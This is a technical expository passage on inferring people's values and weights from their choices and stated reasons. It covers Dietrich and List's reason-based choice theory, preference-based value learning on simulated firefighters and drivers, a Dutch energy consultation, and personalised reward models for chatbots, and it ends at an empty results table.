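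The main step in the proof shows that the ranking of two combinations of properties doesn't depend on which pair of options has them or which other properties motivate the person. Suppose one pair of options appears to the person as {healthy} and {sweet} when M is the set of motivating properties, and another pair appears the same way when the set is M′. Now suppose that only the properties in both M and M′ motivate the person. The options in each pair have none of the properties dropped from that pair's original set, so by the second axiom both preferences stay the same. By the first axiom, the two healthy options are now equally good to the person, and so are the two sweet ones. The person must therefore rank both pairs in the same way.

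Dietrich and List discuss an apparent counterexample to the second axiom. Someone prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. The preference reverses when "Bordeaux is served at dinner" becomes a motivating property, although neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List reply that another property, such as "the food is sophisticated", must have become motivating at the same time. This is plausible here, but if one can always add another property, one can defend the axiom against any evidence.

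### A weighing relation without numbers

The weighing relation does not have to be a sum, and it may not even be possible to represent it with numbers. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, every car on the market has exactly two of three properties. The Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and green (environmentally friendly), and the Hybrid is big and green. A buyer, Quentin, ranks them as follows:

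| Motivating properties | Quentin's ranking | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, big | Hummer, Beetle, Hybrid | {fast, big} > {fast} > {big} |
| Big, green | Hybrid, Hummer, Beetle | {big, green} > {big} > {green} |
| Fast, green | Beetle, Hybrid, Hummer | {fast, green} > {green} > {fast} |
| All three | All equal | {fast, big} = {big, green} = {fast, green} |

Each row shows a different part of the weighing relation. Together, the rows show that fast outranks big, big outranks green, and green outranks fast. No numbers can represent this cycle, even though each of Quentin's rankings is consistent.

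The cycle is possible only because some kinds of car are missing from the market. If there were also cars with just one of the properties, Quentin would have to put the fast one, the big one and the green one in a consistent order when all three properties motivated him. By the two axioms, the same order would apply when only two of the properties motivated him, so there could be no cycle. Dietrich and List prove more generally that the weighing relation is a consistent ranking if, for every possible combination of properties, there is an option with exactly those properties.

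Even a consistent ranking doesn't have to come from adding up weights. The diner who wanted red wine with beef and white wine with fish violated the independence condition of the additive theorem, but a weighing relation can still put {beef, red} above {beef, white} and {fish, white} above {fish, red}. Whether red wine counts for or against a meal then depends on the main course. Philosophers call the view that reasons work like this holism. If holism is true, the weighing relation is much harder to learn, because ten properties can form up to 1,024 combinations, each with its own place in the ranking, while an additive model needs only ten weights.

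When people do add up weights, a ranking of a few options is still consistent with very different weights. In Dietrich and List's example, someone wants health care to be available to everyone and cheap for them, and puts availability first. A weight of 2 on availability and 1 on low cost would fit their ranking, but so would weights of 100 and 1.

The weighing relation is unique for any two combinations the person might have to compare. However, this result assumes we already know which properties motivate the person on each occasion. Someone who saw only which cars Quentin preferred would not have the information in the first column of the table.

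### A new reason or a different weighing?

Suppose Pia usually prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. In a canteen with a poster about healthy eating, she prefers the healthy one. There are at least two explanations:

| | The poster adds a motivating property | The poster changes the weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Motivating properties without the poster | Sweet | Sweet, healthy, "there is a poster" |
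| Motivating properties with the poster | Sweet, healthy | Sweet, healthy, "there is a poster" |
| Ranking without the poster | {sweet} > { } | {sweet, healthy} = {sweet} > {healthy} = { } |
| Ranking with the poster | {sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { } | The same order, with "there is a poster" in every combination |

In the first explanation, Pia starts to care about health when she sees the poster. In the second, the same three properties always motivate her, but health makes a difference only in combination with the poster. Both explanations predict the same choices among all four cakes, with or without the poster.

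Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, prove that any explanation in which the motivating properties change has an equivalent in which they stay the same. A record of choices therefore can't prove that a person's reasons have changed. An explanation in which the motivating properties stay the same doesn't always have an equivalent in which they change, if that equivalent may use only properties of the options themselves. For example, a polite guest may avoid taking the last fruit of its kind, and so choose one of several big bananas over the only big apple. If size is the only property of the fruit we consider, a change in how much size matters can't explain this choice, because both fruits are big. We need a property that also depends on what else is in the basket.

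The two kinds of explanation portray the person differently. Dietrich and List associate changes in the motivating properties with limited rationality, such as when redescribing the same options changes someone's choice. They associate fixed properties that refer to the context with more sophisticated behaviour, such as following a rule of politeness, but allow exceptions in both cases. Moral theories raise a similar problem. *What matters and how it matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) describes these theories by which properties matter and how, and points out that a theory's verdicts about which acts are permissible don't fully determine the theory.

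New situations can help us choose between the explanations, because the theory lets us use what we learned in one context to predict choices in another. Suppose that since Pia got a letter from her doctor, she has chosen only between cakes that differ in one property, and her choices show that health and sweetness both matter to her now. Which will she choose if one cake is healthy but not sweet and the other is sweet but not healthy?

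In the first explanation, health and sweetness both motivate her, as they did when she saw the poster. Her choices in the canteen show that she ranks {healthy} above {sweet}, so we can predict that she will choose the healthy cake. In the second explanation, every combination also includes "there is a letter", and her choices in the canteen don't show how she ranks such combinations. If she chose the healthy cake, that would support the first explanation, because the second gives us no reason to expect that choice. If she didn't, we would have to revise the first explanation, but the second could still be right.

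Dietrich and List prove that predictions of this kind are correct if the explanation also holds in the new situations. But we don't know in advance whether it will, and they don't test this on real choices. They expect psychologically realistic explanations to do better in new situations than explanations that fit past choices by coincidence. This seems likely, but it means we need some idea of what is psychologically realistic.

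### Looking for the properties in the choices

Dietrich and List (2013), in *Reason-Based Rationalization*, also try to infer from choices which properties motivate people. Someone who picks the larger of two T-shirts may have picked it for its size or because it was blue. To show that size matters, we need a choice between two shirts that differ only in size, or at least between two with no intermediate combination of properties that the person has compared with either shirt.

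A second test works even if a shop never offers large and small shirts together. Suppose a customer always takes the darkest of the large shirts and the lightest of the small ones. Size reverses the preference between dark and light, so size must matter to the customer. Both tests compare only choices made in similar contexts, because someone who buys moisturiser instead of sunscreen on a cloudy day may still care about sun protection on a sunny one.

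From a record of choices, this procedure produces exactly one list of motivating properties for each context and one set of preferences between combinations of properties. Other lists and preferences may fit the same record, and sometimes the procedure's own result doesn't fit it. In Dietrich and List's example, a voter supports experienced candidates in one election and young ones in the next. A simple explanation is that experience motivated the voter in the first election and youth in the second. If every candidate is either experienced or young, but not both, a dislike of young candidates could also explain the voter's choice in the first election.

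Since no comparison separates the two properties, the procedure counts both as motivating the voter in both elections. Explaining the first election then requires ranking {experienced} above {young}, and explaining the second requires the reverse. No single weighing relation can do both, so the procedure fails even though a simple explanation exists. This problem might disappear if one candidate were both young and experienced, whereas the mixing ambiguity remains however varied the options are.

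### Coffee in red cups

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Dietrich and List on reasons* raises a similar problem. Suppose Rosa prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. If "tastes of coffee" is her only motivating property, and she likes it, we can predict that she will take the coffee. But "comes in a red cup" predicts her choice equally well, although the colour is not a reason for her. This is a serious problem for Dietrich and List, who want their theory to identify people's reasons and not just predict their choices.

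The simplest reply is to swap the cups. If Rosa takes coffee in a blue cup over tea in a red one, a liking for red can't explain her choice. This assumes that swapping the cups doesn't change her reasons. But the theory allows motivating properties to depend on the context, so someone could say that red motivates her when the coffee comes in red cups, and the taste of coffee motivates her when it doesn't. Dietrich and List require the motivating properties to be the same in any two contexts with the same context properties, but this rules out the explanation only if "the coffee comes in red cups" isn't one of the context properties.

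A swap also separates only the properties that it varies. Rosa may want coffee for the caffeine rather than the taste, and to find out we would have to offer her decaf. Some properties always occur together, so no swap can separate them. For example, every food that is 80% fat-free is also 20% fat. People may react differently to the two descriptions, but changing the label tests only the effect of the wording.

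Another reply is to restrict which properties may count as reasons. Dietrich and List would leave out whether a yoghurt's label has an even number of letters, because it is hard to believe that anyone cares. Some restriction is necessary, since a list that included properties like "being coffee in this particular context" could explain any choices. They point out that standard choice theory relies on a similar assumption about what counts as the same option on two occasions. But an observer who leaves out the colour of the cup relies on prior knowledge of what people care about. That knowledge is usually reliable, but it would mislead the observer about someone who does choose drinks by the colour of the cup.

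Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define motivating properties as those that are reasons for the person's preferences. This would exclude the red cup, but we would have to know Rosa's reasons before applying the theory, so the theory couldn't explain what makes something a reason. Schwarz adds that the definition would make it unclear why attention should matter, though Dietrich and List suggest that changes in attention explain some reversals. Rosa might notice the red cup more than anything else on the table without choosing the coffee because of it.

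### Asking for reasons

We could also ask Rosa why she chose the coffee. Dietrich and List accept what people say as evidence, along with measurements of brain activity, and see no strong scientific reason to use only choices. Some software that learns people's values combines choices with stated motivations. Dietrich and List suggest, as a hypothesis for which they give no experimental evidence, that people may know which properties they care about better than they know what made them care. For example, Pia might correctly say that she took the cake because it was healthy, without realising that the poster had influenced her.

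If we use Rosa's answer, we assume that she is sincere, that she knows her own reasons and that we understand her words as she does. The first two assumptions can easily fail. Dietrich and List note that people who face criticism often pretend to have had better reasons than they did. We can check some answers against choices. If Rosa says that she likes the taste and then takes coffee in a blue cup, we have more reason to believe her. But we most need people's answers when two properties always occur together, and then no choice can show whether the answer is true.

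Even a sincere and accurate answer may not name a motivating property. In another of Schwarz's examples, you carry an umbrella and give the rain as your reason. That is a good reason, but it is raining whether or not you carry the umbrella. Carrying it is better because you stay dry and warm, though your arm gets slightly uncomfortable. Schwarz therefore distinguishes two kinds of reasons: things that ultimately matter to a person, such as being warm, and facts that suggest an action will promote those things, such as the rain. Dietrich and List's theory covers only the first kind, but people often mention the second when asked why they did something.

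An observer who sees you carry an umbrella when it rains could mistakenly list rain among the things you care about. To avoid this mistake, the observer could ask whether you would still carry the umbrella in the rain if you were sure to stay dry without it. If you say no, the rain mattered only because it would have made you wet.

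## Learning the meaning of values from labelled comparisons

Asking Rosa why she chose the coffee helps only if she knows her reasons and is willing to give them. Questions about a single value avoid this problem. Someone who doesn't care about the climate can still say which of two routes is more sustainable, and the answer depends only on what they take sustainability to be. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, whose route example opened this discussion, use such answers in a two-stage method. In the first stage, people compare options on one named value, and an algorithm learns what that value means. In the second, another algorithm learns from a record of someone's behaviour how much weight they give each value. Somebody has to name the values first, because the method doesn't identify them.

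### Grading one value at a time

One of their examples is a firefighter in a burning high-rise. *Professionalism* means following good practice, such as preparing the equipment before tackling the fire. *Proximity* means saving as many lives as possible, whatever the danger. Going in to evacuate people scores high on proximity but may score low on professionalism if the fire is severe.

An expert sees two sequences of actions and grades how much more professional the first is than the second. A grade of 0.5 means that they are equally professional, and a grade near 1 means that the first is far more professional. The method interprets the grades with the Bradley–Terry formula:

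grade = 1 / (1 + e^−(gap in professionalism)).

A grade of 0.88 therefore stands for a gap of 2 points, and 0.95 for a gap of about 3. The earlier sections used this formula for the probability of a choice, but here it only converts a gap into a number between 0 and 1, so it doesn't assume that anyone's choices vary.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. A neural network gives every action in every situation a score for professionalism. At first, the scores are arbitrary.
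2. For each graded pair, the algorithm adds up the scores along each sequence and converts the gap between the two totals into a predicted grade.
3. It adjusts the network to bring the predictions closer to the expert's grades, and returns to step 2 with more pairs.

It does the same for proximity with a separate network.

If we instead watched a very professional firefighter, we would learn only which action is the most professional in each situation. We also need to know how the other actions compare in professionalism, because a firefighter who also cares about proximity may choose one of them.

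Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that grades can supply this information. Their first proposition is that if the network reproduces all the grades exactly, its score for every sequence in the data equals the true score plus a constant, because matching the grades means matching the gaps between scores. The proof requires a chain of comparisons that connects all the sequences. If the expert compared A with B and C with D, but never compared A or B with C or D, we couldn't tell whether A was more professional than C.

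This result covers only sequences that the expert has graded. Another proposition extends it to all sequences if a value's score is a weighted sum of p known features, such as time and fuel. In the best case, comparisons among p + 1 sequences are enough to recover the score exactly. For example, with three features, four trips are enough if we take the differences in features between the first trip and each of the others, and none of these three differences is a weighted sum of the other two. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the score has this form or which trips to pick, so the method needs many more comparisons.

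### From behaviour to weights

The second stage keeps the content fixed and applies inverse reinforcement learning. It only has to find one weight per value, because each action's total reward is now a weighted sum of known scores.

The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and works out how an agent with those weights would behave, assuming that the agent takes better actions more often. It counts how often this simulated agent would take each action in each situation, and compares the counts with those of the real agent. It raises the weight on professionalism if the real agent's actions add up to more professionalism than the simulated agent's, and lowers it if they add up to less. The algorithm repeats this until the two agents behave alike.

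### What the labels add, and for whom

The labels provide evidence that choices don't, and they rule out most of the mixing ambiguity. In the first section, we could replace sustainability with "thrift", the sum of the scores for time and fuel, without changing any of the driver's choices. But a route that saves a lot of time and burns slightly more fuel scores higher on thrift, while the experts would grade it as less sustainable. An account that labels thrift as sustainability would therefore contradict the experts' labels.

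But the labels only show what the graders mean by the word. The method assumes that people all mean roughly the same thing by it and differ only in their weights. Ann and Ben, the two drivers from the first section, don't fit this, because Ben believed his petrol company's scheme made up for half the harm his fuel did. If the graders score fuel as Ann does, the algorithm will give both drivers the same weights, with efficiency counting four times as much as sustainability, and Ben's belief about fuel will look like indifference to it.

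Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail in a multicultural society. They think it is reasonable in some fields, such as medicine, where people broadly agree on what values like patient autonomy mean. The assumption is also useful in practice, because we can compare two people's weights only if the weights apply to the same content.

The method also assumes that people combine values by adding them up with fixed, non-negative weights. This excludes a driver who usually puts efficiency first but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. It also resolves the curvature ambiguity by assuming that any diminishing returns are in the content. The experts' grades could have been used to test this. If they showed that each life saved adds the same amount of proximity, but firefighters acted as if further lives mattered less and less, the diminishing returns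 would have to come from how the firefighters combine their values.

### A common unit for every value

The remaining proposition, mentioned in the first section, concerns the rescaling ambiguity. The learned scores may equal the true ones multiplied by a positive number b, plus a constant, as long as b is the same for every value. If b differs between values, the same weights can produce a different ranking.

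Suppose Hanna, a firefighter, gives professionalism and proximity equal weight. She can contain the fire from a distance, which is 2 points better for professionalism, or go in and evacuate people, which is 3 points better for proximity. She goes in. Now suppose that the graders are reluctant to say that one plan saves lives much better than another, and so report only half of every gap in proximity:

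| Grades | Professionalism gap (favours containing) | Proximity gap (favours evacuating) | Prediction with equal weights | Weights that fit all of Hanna's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 | 3 | Evacuate | 1/2, 1/2 |
| All gaps halved | 1 | 1.5 | Evacuate | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Only proximity gaps halved | 2 | 1.5 | Contain | 1/3, 2/3 |

In the last row, the second stage would still predict Hanna's behaviour correctly, because a doubled weight makes up for the halved scores. But it would estimate that she cares twice as much about proximity as about professionalism, when she cares about them equally. Comparisons between people would be more reliable. If Igor's true weight on proximity is twice his weight on professionalism, the second stage would estimate it as four times, so his ratio would still be double Hanna's.

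The first proposition implies that b is exactly 1 for every value, which would solve this problem, but it assumes that the grades come from the true scores, in the same units that the weights refer to. Human graders don't have access to these units. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that where exact grades are unavailable, people could rate each sequence from, say, 1 to 5, and these ratings could replace the true scores in the formula. A step from 3 to 4 would then count as one point of whichever value the person is rating, so a step of professionalism would equal a step of proximity, even though no rater has compared the two.

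If raters use the whole scale for each value, giving the worst plan a 1 and the best a 5, then one point equals a quarter of that value's range. The weights are then proportional to the swing weights used in decision analysis, and have to change whenever the range does. This convention would be sensible only if raters follow it and readers know they did.

### Firefighters and drivers in simulation

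Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages on simulated agents. One test uses the firefighters' world, which has 1,200 possible states that depend on factors such as the fire's intensity and the firefighter's health. The other uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 segments, and its drivers care about sustainability (using less fuel), comfort (avoiding fast roads) and efficiency (taking less time).

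The tests used simulated agents, not people. The researchers wrote down the true scores for each value and calculated the grades from them, so the grades were exact and in the right units. They also built the agents to share the same content and combine their values with fixed weights. The tests therefore show whether the algorithms work when all the assumptions hold. They don't show whether the assumptions are true of real people.

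For each value, the first stage received 10,000 graded pairs in the firefighter test and 7,000 in the road test. The researchers then checked how often the learned and true content ranked 1,000 random pairs of sequences the same way, using various weights for the values. The rankings agreed about 99% of the time for firefighters and 100% for drivers. The drivers' values were easier to learn because each depends on a single feature, whereas the firefighters' scores follow rules that change with the situation. For instance, evacuating an empty building scores −1 on both values.

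In the second stage, the researchers compared how often the learned agent and the original agent visited each state and action. For firefighters, the average difference was below 0.005, and the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. For example, true weights of 0.4 and 0.6 came out as 0.401 and 0.601.

This precision is partly due to the unusually good data. The researchers calculated the visits from each agent's exact policy instead of estimating them from a sample of its actions, which is equivalent to having unlimited observations. Behaviour also doesn't vary much with the agent's values. A firefighter who cares only about professionalism collects an average of 4.91 professionalism points, and one who cares only about proximity still collects 4.25. With data from only a few dozen real fires, it would be much harder to tell a weight of 0.4 from one of 0.6.

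For drivers, the difference in visits was exactly zero, so the learned agents took equally good routes from every starting point. But some of the weights were wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs of trips ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
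| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The driver in the first row doesn't care about fuel at all, but the algorithm gives sustainability about a seventh of the total weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute such errors to correlation between values. Over the same distance, a main road takes much less time and uses less fuel than a residential street, so a driver who wants to save either time or fuel will usually prefer the main road. Comfort favours the residential street, and the algorithm mostly gets its weight roughly right.

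The drivers' choices could not reveal their exact weights, because they always took the best route, and the best route stays the same over a range of weights. The mixing ambiguity was not the cause, since the content was known almost perfectly. The last column suggests that other choices could help. With the wrong weights, the algorithm misjudged about one in twenty random pairs of trips for the first driver, though some of these may have been near-ties. If the driver had also said which of two bad routes was better, the observer could have narrowed down the weights.

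### From one agent to a society

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to a group of people. Each person now compares pairs of sequences, saying which is better with respect to each value and which they prefer overall. The algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value, sorts the people into clusters and finds a set of weights for each cluster.

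The algorithm alternates between two steps. First it puts each person into the cluster whose weights best predict their overall preferences. Then it adjusts the content of the values and the clusters' weights to fit everybody's answers better, giving priority to the answers about single values. Every so often, some of the people answer questions about new sequences, which are generated from the current estimate of how the clusters behave. Without these questions, the algorithm might learn scores that fit the original comparisons but lead to bad decisions elsewhere.

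Three measures, all between 0 and 1, describe the result:

- *Coherence* is the share of comparisons on a single value that the shared content ranks as the person did, averaged over people.
- *Representativeness* is the same for overall preferences, using the weights of each person's cluster.
- *Conciseness* is the share of pairs on which the two most similar clusters disagree. If it is close to zero, at least two of the clusters are nearly redundant.

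The researchers again used simulated agents with identical content. One society had 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights. The other had 28 drivers with 14 sets of weights, who valued achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps). They compared the new algorithm, SVSL-P, with an earlier version that asks no further questions and with PbMORL, an existing algorithm to which they added a clustering step. The figures are averages over ten runs:

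| Society and algorithm | Clusters | Coherence for each value | Representativeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, earlier version | 2 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Firefighters, PbMORL | 2–4 | 0.86, 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Firefighters, SVSL-P | 4–5 | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Drivers, earlier version | 1–5 | 0.78, 0.68, 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Drivers, PbMORL | 5–9 | 0.88, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
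| Drivers, SVSL-P | 4–6 | 0.89, 0.88, 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

SVSL-P has the highest coherence and representativeness in both societies. For drivers, it predicts overall preferences correctly 91% of the time but gets a quarter of the comfort comparisons wrong, even though all the drivers mean the same thing by comfort. A model can therefore predict people's preferences well while learning one of their values incorrectly, and the weight it gives "comfort" is then partly a weight on something else.

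The algorithm also asks a large number of follow-up questions. In the firefighter test, the settings imply that it paused 400 times and each time asked 11 of the society's 15 agents to compare 300 pairs. That makes about 1.3 million comparisons, each covering both values as well as the overall preference. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that real applications would have to ask fewer questions.

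### Labels without grades

The agents in the societies say only which of two sequences is better, or that the two are equal. People find this easier than giving exact grades, but the answers don't show how much better one sequence is. If an agent says plan A is more professional than plan B, the Bradley–Terry formula fits this answer better the further A's score is above B's, so a consistent set of answers sets no upper limit on the scale of the scores.

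The scale of the scores has to come from elsewhere. For firefighters, the network limits scores to between −1 and 1, the range of the true scores. For drivers, the program cuts off scores below −100 and above 100. It also treats the answer "A is better" as a grade of 0.9 instead of 1, which pulls the gap between any two plans' scores towards 2.2 points, the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, however much the plans differ. The weights in each cluster sum to one.

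The paper gives technical reasons for some of these choices. The cut-off prevents numerical overflow, and the grade of 0.9 keeps the network from fitting the answers too closely. These choices make the scores finite but provide no evidence that a point of safety is worth the same as a point of comfort. The agents' overall preferences can't provide it either, because they depend only on each weight multiplied by its score.

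None of the three measures would reveal a mistake here, so an algorithm could score a perfect 1 for coherence and representativeness and still report the wrong weights. Suppose we double all the safety scores and halve the weight on safety in every cluster relative to the other weights. Each value still ranks the sequences in the same order, so coherence doesn't change. Every cluster's overall ranking also stays the same, so representativeness and conciseness don't change either.

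### When choices and reasons conflict

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses data from real people and doesn't assume that everyone links values to options in the same way. The data come from 2020, when the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents about its energy policy. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options, such as letting the municipality take the lead or generating energy on a large scale in a few places. They could also write down their reasons, and 876 gave at least one.

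Four annotators marked the values that the residents mentioned. Liscio and colleagues kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. Their model of value content is a table of which values are relevant to which options. Every resident starts with the same table, in which a value is relevant to an option if residents mentioned it in at least 20 of their written reasons for that option. Each resident also has a ranking of the five values, which the model uses instead of numerical weights.

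Suppose Jelle gives 60 points to large-scale generation and 40 to the municipality's plan. In the initial table, only cost-effectiveness and nature are relevant to large-scale generation, but all five values are relevant to the municipality's plan. If we score each value by adding up the points of the options it is relevant to, cost-effectiveness and nature get 100 each, and the other three get 40. But Jelle doesn't mention costs in his reasons. He writes that large-scale generation would protect the landscape, and that the municipality should act because somebody has to take charge.

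Liscio and colleagues give people's stated reasons priority over their choices. Jelle supports the municipality's plan because of leadership, so their method treats the two values ranked above leadership as irrelevant to that plan for him and removes them from his table. Cost-effectiveness and nature drop to 60 points each. The method then uses his reasons to break the ties, putting nature ahead of cost-effectiveness, and leadership ahead of cooperation and self-determination. His final ranking is nature, cost-effectiveness, leadership and then the other two, so cost-effectiveness is still second although he never mentioned it.

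To test several versions of the method, two evaluators read residents' choices and written reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each resident. Where the evaluators agreed, the full method, which used both choices and reasons, matched them 2.64 times as often as a method that used only choices. The full method did only slightly better than a method that used only the reasons.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of using written reasons. The choice-only method ranked cost-effectiveness first or joint first for everyone, because the initial table made it relevant to all six options. The researchers also tested only pairs of values on which the methods disagreed, so the ratio would probably be smaller across all pairs. The evaluators weren't a very reliable standard. They agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both made, and nobody asked the residents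 themselves.

Trusting reasons over choices rests on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deliberating. If Jelle's choice came from weighing his values, those values should appear in his explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of trust a normative assumption, because neither the points nor the text can show which of them to believe. Someone might write about the landscape because it sounds better than saving money, and the method would then wrongly correct the table to fit the explanation.

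Liscio and colleagues therefore also propose going back to the residents whose choices and reasons conflict most. They simulated this by training a language model to recognise values in the text, giving it the annotators' labels for those residents first. This worked no better than picking residents at random. The residents with the largest apparent conflicts had often written very little, which left most of their values tied in the ranking based on reasons. In a live consultation, the municipality could ask these residents whether the software had correctly identified the values in their text and, if it had, whether they wanted to change their points or add to their reasons.

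## Splitting many users' ratings into shared values and personal weights

Many people will click on the better of two chatbot answers, but few would grade hundreds of answers for honesty and then again for warmth. Developers therefore have plenty of data on overall preferences but very few labels for individual values. Some researchers hope to infer the values by comparing different users' choices. If everyone judges answers by the same few values and differs only in how much weight they give each one, the pattern of disagreement between users may show what those values are.

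### Shared base functions

An ordinary reward model pools everybody's ratings and gives each answer a single score, r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, training adjusts the scores to reduce the average of

log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

This loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the two score the same and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If half the users like blunt answers and half like gentle ones, the pooled model scores both kinds about equally and serves neither group well.

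Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, replace the single score with a few *base reward functions* that all users share. User u's reward for an answer is

r_u(answer) = w_u1 × b₁(answer) + w_u2 × b₂(answer) + … + w_uK × b_K(answer).

The b's are the value content and the w's are the user's weights, which can't be negative and must sum to one. The idea comes from recommender systems, which can predict how much someone will like thousands of films from a few ratings because a few patterns of taste explain most of the variation.

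To build the base functions, Bose and colleagues take an existing reward model that converts each prompt and answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an *embedding*. Each base function is a weighted sum of these numbers. The program leaves the embedding alone and looks for the base functions and the users' weights that together minimise

the sum over users of [the average over that user's pairs of log(1 + e^−(r_u(chosen) − r_u(rejected)))].

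For a new user, the method keeps the base functions fixed and fits only the weights. With five base functions, that means finding five numbers instead of 4,096, so a handful of ratings may be enough.

Shenfeld and colleagues use the same kind of model in their system, PReF, but allow negative weights. A new user compares 10 to 20 pairs of answers, each chosen because PReF's prediction for it is the most uncertain. In a test with real users, people preferred PReF's answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. We can't tell from this figure how much the personal weights contributed, because a reward model that suited everyone a little better would also have won.

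### What the ratings leave open

Neither training objective has a term for honesty or any other value, so the mixing ambiguity applies in full. Enough ratings would fix each user's total for each answer, apart from a constant for each prompt. If the users differ enough, the ratings would also fix the *span* of the base functions (all the totals they can produce), but not any single base function.

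Shenfeld and colleagues noticed the problem because the numbers in their model sometimes grew very large during training. They added a penalty on the sum of each user's squared weights. This made training more stable, but it doesn't rule out rotations, and neither does the penalty for recommender systems in the first section.

LoRe's rule that weights are non-negative and sum to one is stricter, but it still leaves several solutions. Suppose Selma and Tomas judge answers by honesty and warmth. Selma's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and Tomas's are 0.4 and 0.6. All of these models follow LoRe's rule and predict the same choices for both of them:

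| Base functions | Selma's weights | Tomas's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty; warmth | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 0.8 honesty + 0.2 warmth; 0.2 honesty + 0.8 warmth | 5/6, 1/6 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| 0.7 honesty + 0.3 warmth; 0.4 honesty + 0.6 warmth | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1.3 honesty − 0.3 warmth; 1.2 warmth − 0.2 honesty | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |

For example, if a blunt answer scores 2 points higher than a gentle one on honesty and 2 points lower on warmth, its overall score is 0.8 points higher for Selma and 0.4 points lower for Tomas. So in every row, Selma picks it 69% of the time and Tomas 40%.

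The rule does prevent rescaling one value separately. If we doubled the honesty scores and halved their weights, Selma's weights would sum to 0.65 and Tomas's to 0.8, and no common factor would bring both sums back to one. But this works only on the assumption that everyone has the same total weight to distribute. In the train survey, Greta may have cared twice as much as Finn about both time and money. Weights that follow the rule can't represent that difference with those two values alone, so the program would need another base function to account for it.

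The rule doesn't exclude blends, because it only requires each user's total to be an average of the base functions. The base functions therefore have to be at least as extreme as the users, and we can always make them more extreme. Even a user who cared only about honesty wouldn't let us exclude blends, since the model in the last row would give this person weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

The choice between these models can matter for new users. Uma has weights of 0.9 on honesty and 0.1 on warmth. If the program has learned Selma's and Tomas's totals as the base functions, as in the third row, no average of the two puts as much weight on honesty as Uma does. The closest the program can get is to give her the same weights as Selma. For an answer that is 1 point more honest and 3 points less warm than its rival, Selma's total is 0.2 points lower but Uma's is 0.6 points higher, so the program would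 predict the wrong choice for Uma. PReF could match Uma's weights by putting a weight of 5/3 on Selma's total and −2/3 on Tomas's.

### Planting preferences to see if a program finds them

All this assumes that users' personal weights help to predict their choices in the first place. Eldagla and colleagues tested this with a method called Reward Basis Decomposition. It splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

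w_u = w_shared + d_u.

Both parts can be negative, and penalties keep the reward functions from growing too large. The ratings determine only the sum of the two parts, so the penalties determine how much of that sum counts as shared. Setting every d_u to zero gives everyone the same reward function, and the loss of accuracy shows how much the personal deviations contributed.

A method that finds no personal preferences may be bad at finding them, so Eldagla and colleagues first tested theirs on 60 simulated users whose preferences were known. Each user liked a few of ten concepts and disliked a few others. A language model wrote 1,200 answers to 60 prompts, and all the users judged the same answers. If each user had judged answers written for them, a program could have done well by recognising those answers, without learning who liked what. In 37% of the distinct pairs of answers, at least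 two users disagreed about which was better.

On prompts that were new to the program, a single reward function for everyone predicted 52% of choices correctly, barely better than guessing. Each user's own function predicted 91%, and the true functions would have predicted all of them. Predicting a user's choices with another user's function lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points in this run and by about 40 on average over four runs.

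The program was much worse at identifying individual users. In a related test, it matched only about half of them to their own planted preferences. It also predicted well without finding ten values, so we can't infer from good predictions how many values people have. With only one base function, it reached 89%, because users could have positive or negative weights on it. LoRe scored 51% with one base function, since its rule gives everybody the same reward function in that case, but 89% with two. A function and its opposite with non-negative weights can express the same preferences as one function with weights of either sign.

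The second test used real answers from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from their own live conversations with chatbots. Eldagla and colleagues removed any existing preference along one direction in the embedding, such as the one for confident-sounding answers, then gave two groups of users opposite preferences along it. With 15 pairs per user and an added signal half as large as the typical difference between two answers, accuracy on new pairs rose from 54% to 83%. So having little data per user doesn't prevent the method from finding a preference of this strength, at least if it divides people cleanly into two groups.

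### No reliable gain with real ratings

Eldagla and colleagues then applied the method to the real preferences in PRISM and in Community Alignment, a study of 15,000 people in five countries. From the latter, they used 200 English-language users with a median of 225 rated pairs each. The table compares predictions from one shared reward function with predictions that also use each person's own preferences:

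| Data | Shared function only | With personal preferences |
|---|---|---|
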